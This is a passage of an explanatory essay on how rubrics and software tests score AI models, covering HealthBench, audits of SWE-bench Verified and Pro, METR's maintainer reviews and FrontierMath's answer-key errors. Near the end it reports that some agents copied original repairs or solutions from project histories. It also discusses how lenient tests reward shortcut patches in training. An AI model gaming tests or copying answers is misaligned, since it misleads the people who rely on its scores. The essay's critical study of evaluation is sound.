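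Physicians also scored low on the Chinese test. Zheng and colleagues had physicians answer 285 of its cases and other physicians grade the answers, which met an average of only 10.2 of the 30 criteria, or 34%. The cases were hard because the team had removed those on which leading models did well. Most of the physicians who wrote or graded answers were also still in training. Even so, if qualified doctors meet only a third of the criteria, the rubrics probably require more than a doctor would normally write. Doctors' unaided answers also scored poorly on the original HealthBench. OpenAI noted, as The Decoder reported, that doctors don't usually answer medical questions in the style of a chatbot.

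Some evidence suggests that the models' lead is more than an effect of long checklists. OpenAI had a separate panel of physicians compare 3,500 answers from doctors and models. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant above the doctors on every quality it assessed, including accuracy and communication, and found that the model less often missed danger signs or failed to ask for missing context. These ratings are closer to experts' overall judgement than those of the model judges in Mahmoud's study, but OpenAI has an interest in the result. The panel also judged written replies, not patient outcomes.

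### Adding up the criteria

Rubrics preserve reasons that a single grade or choice would lose. In one of Gunjal's examples, about a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic, the rubric gives 5 points for recommending the right first dose of sodium bicarbonate and 4 for explaining why the doctor starts with only part of the calculated amount. A physician who disagrees can point to the criterion she would change. Partial credit also lets a model learn from an answer that is partly right. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics for mathematics that penalise faulty steps even when the final answer is correct.

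The evidence that rubrics make grading more repeatable is mixed. Gunjal and colleagues found that language models of every size were better at recognising a practitioner-approved answer when they had a rubric, and the smallest benefited most. However, when the team trained models with different judges, the HealthBench scores were higher with rubrics but hardly more consistent, ranging from 0.250 to 0.279 with rubrics and from 0.220 to 0.254 without.

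Critics object that a list of criteria does not record how an expert weighs and combines them. *GAPS* (2025) argues that HealthBench's physicians gave no clear rationale for ranking one criterion above another. Adding up points also assumes that the value of each item does not depend on the rest of the answer. In the warfarin example, the rubric always awards 4 points for a list of bleeding signs, which is useful if the patient may take ibuprofen but matters much less if the reply has already persuaded him to take something else.

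Setting a minimum score does not solve this. Zheng and colleagues give an answer no credit if it meets fewer than 10 of its 30 criteria, and rising credit after that. An answer that meets 15 scores 6/21, or 29%, which is 21 points lower than the 50% it would otherwise get. The models' scores were 19 to 22 points lower under this rule. The team presents this drop as a gap in clinical coverage, but most of it comes from the formula. All the criteria count equally, so an answer can also pass the minimum without the most important warning.

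A physician can restore some of her judgement about combinations by writing a conditional criterion, such as "if the reply allows ibuprofen, it lists the signs of bleeding". But she has to think of each combination beforehand. The surgeons left out most of their own decisions when teaching, which suggests that she will miss some.

Goldberg's results show that a simple sum can still predict as well as an expert, but his patients did not change their test scores to suit the formula. Training changes a model's answers to raise their rubric scores, so a sum that ranks ordinary answers well may rank that model's answers badly.

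## Software tests in place of a maintainer's review

To use a rubric, a physician or a language model has to judge whether an answer meets each criterion. Programmers can often automate that step by writing tests, which are short programs that run a piece of software and check that it does what it should. AI developers rely heavily on such tests to score coding models. The tests then replace the judgement of the maintainers, who look after a software project and decide which changes to accept.

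### How SWE-bench turns a repair into a task

Anyone can read the code of an open-source project and propose changes to it. The project keeps its files and their history in a repository. A user who finds a fault describes it in an issue, and a contributor writes a patch (a set of changed lines) and submits it as a pull request. A maintainer reviews the pull request, often asks for changes, and merges it into the main code when she is satisfied.

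SWE-bench, a benchmark released in 2023, consists of past repairs from 12 projects written in Python. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how it works. The model receives the issue text and the repository as it stood before the repair, and has to write a patch without seeing the tests. Some tests, written by the person who made the original repair, fail on the old code and pass once the fault is fixed. Others pass both before and after the repair, so they catch a patch that breaks something else. The patch counts as correct only if every test passes.

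The maintainer's comments on the original repair and the versions she sent back do not affect the score. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, three per task, and kept 500 that seemed fair as a smaller set called SWE-bench Verified.

### What else a maintainer looks for

*What Makes a GitHub Issue Ready for Copilot?* (2025) cites earlier research showing that maintainers decide whether to accept a change based on its quality, test coverage and fit with the project's style and architecture. They also care whether others can read the code and whether the patch changes only what it needs to. Many of their conventions, such as where a new function belongs, are relational knowledge in Collins's sense, and some projects write them down for contributors. It is harder to state how far a patch may depart from the usual design and still be acceptable.

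Suppose an issue reports that a function called `average` crashes when it receives an empty list, and asks for it to return `None` instead. The maintainer's own repair included a small helper function, `is_empty`, and her tests import it:

```python
from stats import average, is_empty

assert average([]) is None
assert average([2, 4]) == 3
```

A model that has seen only the issue submits this patch:

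```python
def average(values):
    if len(values) == 0:
        return None
    return sum(values) / len(values)
```

The patch fixes the fault, but the tests stop at their first line because they use `is_empty`, which does not exist in the code and is not mentioned in the issue. The model therefore fails the task.

Now suppose the tests import only `average`, and another model submits this:

```python
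def average(values):
    try:
        return sum(values) / len(values)
    except Exception:
        return None
```

Both checks pass, but a maintainer would probably refuse this patch because it also hides every other error. Given text instead of numbers, the old code stopped with an error message, whereas the new code returns `None` and the program continues.

### Tests that reject correct patches

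OpenAI looked for overly strict tests in SWE-bench Verified and published its results in February 2026. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of these problems. Of the 138 problems, 35.5% had tests that enforced a particular way of writing the solution, 18.8% had tests that checked for functions the description did not ask for, and 5.1% had other faults.

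One task came from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. As in the `is_empty` example, the task's tests import a function, `get_annotation`, that the issue does not mention. Another task came from a pull request that fixed three issues at once in SymPy, a mathematics library. The task describes only one of the issues, but the tests cover all three.

The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI chose, which were ones a model often failed. That share amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If the other problems are sound, a model that writes correct patches but cannot guess unstated details could score at most about 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%.

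Some models had an advantage on the flawed problems because they had been trained on the repositories. One task from Django, a web framework, required a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue did not clearly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had introduced this parameter at about that version. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Those 31 account for 6.2 percentage points, about as much as the best score had risen in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of some tasks or their original repairs.

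OpenAI therefore recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, which Scale AI had built in a similar way. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes a public set of 731 tasks in four programming languages. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* and estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks. AI agents reviewed these and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken. In a separate review, engineers judged 249 broken.

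Both audits are OpenAI's own, and its models compete on these benchmarks. The second audit's estimate may be too low, because nobody gave the 445 unflagged tasks the same detailed review. It could also be too high, since the engineers knew that a filter had already flagged the tasks they were reviewing and may have been readier to find fault.

Outside checks broadly agree that there is a problem, but not on its main cause. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, done with help from Anthropic's model Claude. Its author found that the tests were most often too lenient. In one task, the software was supposed to let users register without an email address, but both tests supplied one. A reader who had audited the whole set replied that 15 to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable because they were ambiguous or the tests were too narrow.

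### Patches that pass the tests and still need work

The research organisation METR has compared test results with human review in two studies. In its *Research Update* (2025), an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large open-source projects, which had taken the original maintainers an average of 1.3 hours each. The agent's patches passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time, plus or minus 19 percentage points.

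METR's researchers then read 15 of the patches and judged that none was ready to merge. They recorded these problems:

| Problem | 11 patches that failed the tests | 4 patches that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or similar faults | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

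One of the four passing patches correctly split text containing emoji, but it duplicated an existing function and added unnecessary checks. The researchers estimated that it would take 15 minutes to fix. The average for all four was 26 minutes.

Four patches is a very small sample. Even if half of all passing patches were fit to merge, a sample of four would contain no mergeable ones about 6% of the time. The researchers also did the review themselves, and both projects have unusually high standards.

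METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) is a stronger study. Four active maintainers from three of the SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The patches covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. METR did not tell the maintainers who wrote each patch. It asked them to judge as they normally would but not to object to missing tests, since nobody had asked the models to write any.

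The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. METR used this figure to adjust the models' results:

adjusted merge rate = share of patches accepted / 0.68.

A model with 34% of its patches accepted would therefore score 50%. After this adjustment, the models' merge rates were on average 24 percentage points below their test scores, and the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

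The maintainers gave three main reasons for refusing a patch that had passed the tests: it did not properly fix the issue, it broke other code, or its quality was too low. Lost judgement about style therefore explains only part of the gap, because some of these patches did not work. The mix of reasons also changed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than its predecessor, but maintainers also refused more of its patches for failures of basic function. Claude Opus 4's merge rate was hardly higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many patches that would earlier have failed the tests now failed only on quality.

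The adjustment is uncertain because it rests on 47 patches. The 95% interval around 68% runs from about 55% to 81%, so the model with 34% of its patches accepted could have an adjusted rate from 42% to 62%. The human patches also had an advantage because contributors had been able to revise them after comments, while each model had one attempt, and because a maintainer might have recognised a patch that her project already contained. METR does not claim that the models could not meet the maintainers' standards, and expects that better instructions or a round of feedback would help.

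The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest each had only one maintainer reviewing patches, so the results don't show whether a larger gap reflects a stricter project or a stricter reviewer.

METR also asked maintainers about a few patches that had failed the tests, and found a wrongly rejected patch for only 1 of 27 issues. This does not necessarily contradict OpenAI's audit, because the two measured different things. OpenAI's engineers checked whether a test could reject a correct patch. If a model's patch failed such a test but was wrong anyway, METR would not count it as wrongly rejected. METR also did not choose its 27 issues at random.

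All these models date from 2025 or earlier. In the discussion *Are LLMs not getting better?*, one writer used METR's data to argue that merge rates had not improved for more than a year. That conclusion is shaky, because METR found only weak evidence that merge rates were rising more slowly than test scores, and the difference was no longer significant when METR included only models that were the best when released. The writer also acknowledged that nobody had measured merge rates as carefully for later models.

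### How the errors affect comparisons and training

Tests that require unstated details lower most models' scores by different amounts. Suppose two models can each write a correct patch for 80 of 100 issues, and 30 of the 100 tasks require a particular name that the issue doesn't give. If correct patches are spread evenly across the tasks, each model solves 56 of the 70 tasks without this requirement and writes 24 correct patches for the other 30. A model that never produces the required name scores 56%. One that reproduces it from training two-thirds of the time scores 72%, although it is no better at programming.

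Lenient tests can rank models in the wrong order. Suppose one model passes 75% of tasks with hasty patches, and a maintainer would merge half of those, while another passes 65% and would have four-fifths of its passing patches merged. The second model produces more usable work despite its lower score. METR saw this kind of difference between developers, with GPT-5 writing substantially lower-quality code than the Anthropic models.

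A lenient test can also make a model look much more capable than it is in absolute terms. METR estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person about 50 minutes if success is judged by the tests, but 8 minutes if it is judged by the maintainers. The estimates are rough because SWE-bench has too few long tasks.

Developers also use tests as the reward in reinforcement learning. In the invented example, the sound patch without `is_empty` would receive no reward, and the patch that hides every error would receive full reward under the more lenient tests. Training on many such tasks would not favour a readable patch over a messy one that passes, and would reward any shortcut the tests do not catch.

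Some models already take shortcuts. In several runs of METR's 2025 study, which METR excluded, its agent found the original human repair online. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. METR warns that optimising for such scores may encourage this behaviour without making models more useful. This is plausible, but METR did not train a model to test it in either of its studies.

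### Mistakes in expert-written answer keys

A benchmark can also be wrong because an expert made a plain mistake. FrontierMath consists of very hard problems that mathematicians wrote for the research organisation Epoch AI, and a program checks each final answer. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reported that, after the full review, Epoch had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350.

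Scores rose after the correction, but the models stayed in roughly the same order, according to posts from Epoch reproduced in backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. We would expect this if the errors were mostly unrelated to how any particular model works. If the answer key is wrong for 30% of problems and every model loses the points for them, a perfect solver scores 70% and weaker models' scores fall by the same proportion.

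These errors differ from the loss of a maintainer's judgement. A mathematician who sees that her answer is wrong will normally correct it, and the problem then works as she intended. SWE-bench Pro contains similar mistakes. In one project, the "is not one of" operator behaved like "is one of". The benchmark includes tests from before the developers fixed this bug, so a model that correctly follows the instructions fails.

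The maintainer who imported `is_empty` made no mistake. She wrote her tests to check her own patch, and they did. They became unfair only when somebody used them to judge every possible patch, and OpenAI identifies this as a general weakness of tests taken from pull requests. More proofreading would remove the faulty answers from FrontierMath and the wrong operator from SWE-bench Pro, but it would not add the maintainer's view of readability to tests that weren't written to check it.

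### Why tests remain useful

Tests take little effort to run and give nearly the same result every time. All the original human patches pass the SWE-bench tests, but METR's maintainers rejected about a third of those they reviewed. Some of these rejections may reflect standards that changed after the project merged the patch, but METR also attributes them to the subjective part of review.

A test is also better evidence on some questions than reading the code. It runs the program, so its result is closer to an outcome label than to an opinion. For 14 of the 15 patches in METR's 2025 study, the tests and the human reviewers agreed on whether the main function worked. The reviewers may have known the test results, which would have made agreement more likely.

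Good tests can preserve expertise that the issue text leaves out. One of METR's tasks was to make Hypothesis, a Python testing library, handle a new kind of type. The agent's patch worked in the ordinary case but ignored any special rule a user had registered for the type, and two of the maintainer's tests caught this. The issue did not mention registered rules, but a comment said to treat the new type much like an existing one, so a careful contributor could probably have found the requirement in the nearby code. This makes it hard to clearly distinguish an unfair test from one that checks whether a programmer has read the project properly.

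Reviewers' decisions also depend on things other than the code. In a survey reported in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), developers said they would be less willing to accept a change without asking for further explanation if an AI system had written it, though the change had passed automated checks. For changes that reorganise code without altering what it does, 146 respondents were less willing to accept the AI version than the human one, and 21 were more willing. This could be prejudice or a reasonable response to the faults METR found. In either case, the same patch might get a different verdict depending on whether reviewers believe a person or an AI wrote it.

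Replacing the tests with real merge decisions would lose information in other ways. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read 353 rejected pull requests that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects. Only 35.7% showed a clear technical failure. Another 31.2% were closed for reasons such as duplication or inactivity, and 33.1% had no visible explanation.

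Their figures show that a merge rate can mislead. Maintainers merged 71% of the pull requests from OpenAI's Codex and 54% of those from Devin, an agent made by Cognition. But clear technical failures accounted for 48% of Codex's rejections in the sample and only 24% of Devin's. If those shares hold for the rejections outside the sample, about 14% of Codex's pull requests failed for technical reasons, compared with 11% of Devin's, despite Codex's higher merge rate. If every unexplained rejection was also a technical failure, the figures are 24% for Codex and 25% for Devin.

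Acceptance is not always a considered judgement either. *AI builds, We Analyze* (2026) examined 387 AI-written changes to build files, which control how a program is assembled. Developers merged 61.4% of them, usually unchanged and as soon as the automated checks had passed, so the tests may have been most of the review for these files.

### Combining tests with review

Cognition has tried to put more of the maintainer's judgement into an automatic score. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 150 tasks built with more than 20 open-source maintainers, who spent over 40 hours on each task. At that rate, the benchmark took over 6,000 hours of expert work, whereas SWE-bench used existing tests.

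FrontierCode addresses both kinds of error. To avoid rejecting a sound patch over a name, a language model can adapt the tests to the patch before running them. To catch patches that work but are unfit to merge, the benchmark adds several checks:

- A program checks that the patch stays within the permitted files and size.
- The model's own tests must fail on the old code, which shows that they detect the original fault.
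- A language model grades readability and fit with the project against the maintainer's rubric.

The maintainer marks some criteria as blockers, and a patch that fails any of them scores zero. This avoids the problem seen in medical rubrics, where an answer could make up for a missed warning with easy points. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model tested, scored 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks.

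One task asks for a new function, `LOG_WARNING`, to print every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. For now, the output is the same either way, so a test of the output would pass. But if somebody later changed `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, only the first line of the warning would go there. A maintainer who expects the code to change can foresee this problem, and her criterion lets the grader check for it.

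Such a criterion could also make the benchmark too strict again. A maintainer might ask for a one-line correction and then merge the patch, but under the benchmark's rule the model gets no credit. Lu and colleagues report no score for human contributors, and METR's 68% suggests that human contributors might score well below 100%, so it is hard to say how poor a score of 13.4% is.

Lu and colleagues also claim greater accuracy than SWE-bench Pro, but they describe the improvement as 81% fewer false positives in one place and 81% fewer errors of both kinds in another. Cognition plans to keep the tasks private so that models cannot learn the answers in training. This also prevents outsiders from auditing the tasks as they audited SWE-bench Pro.
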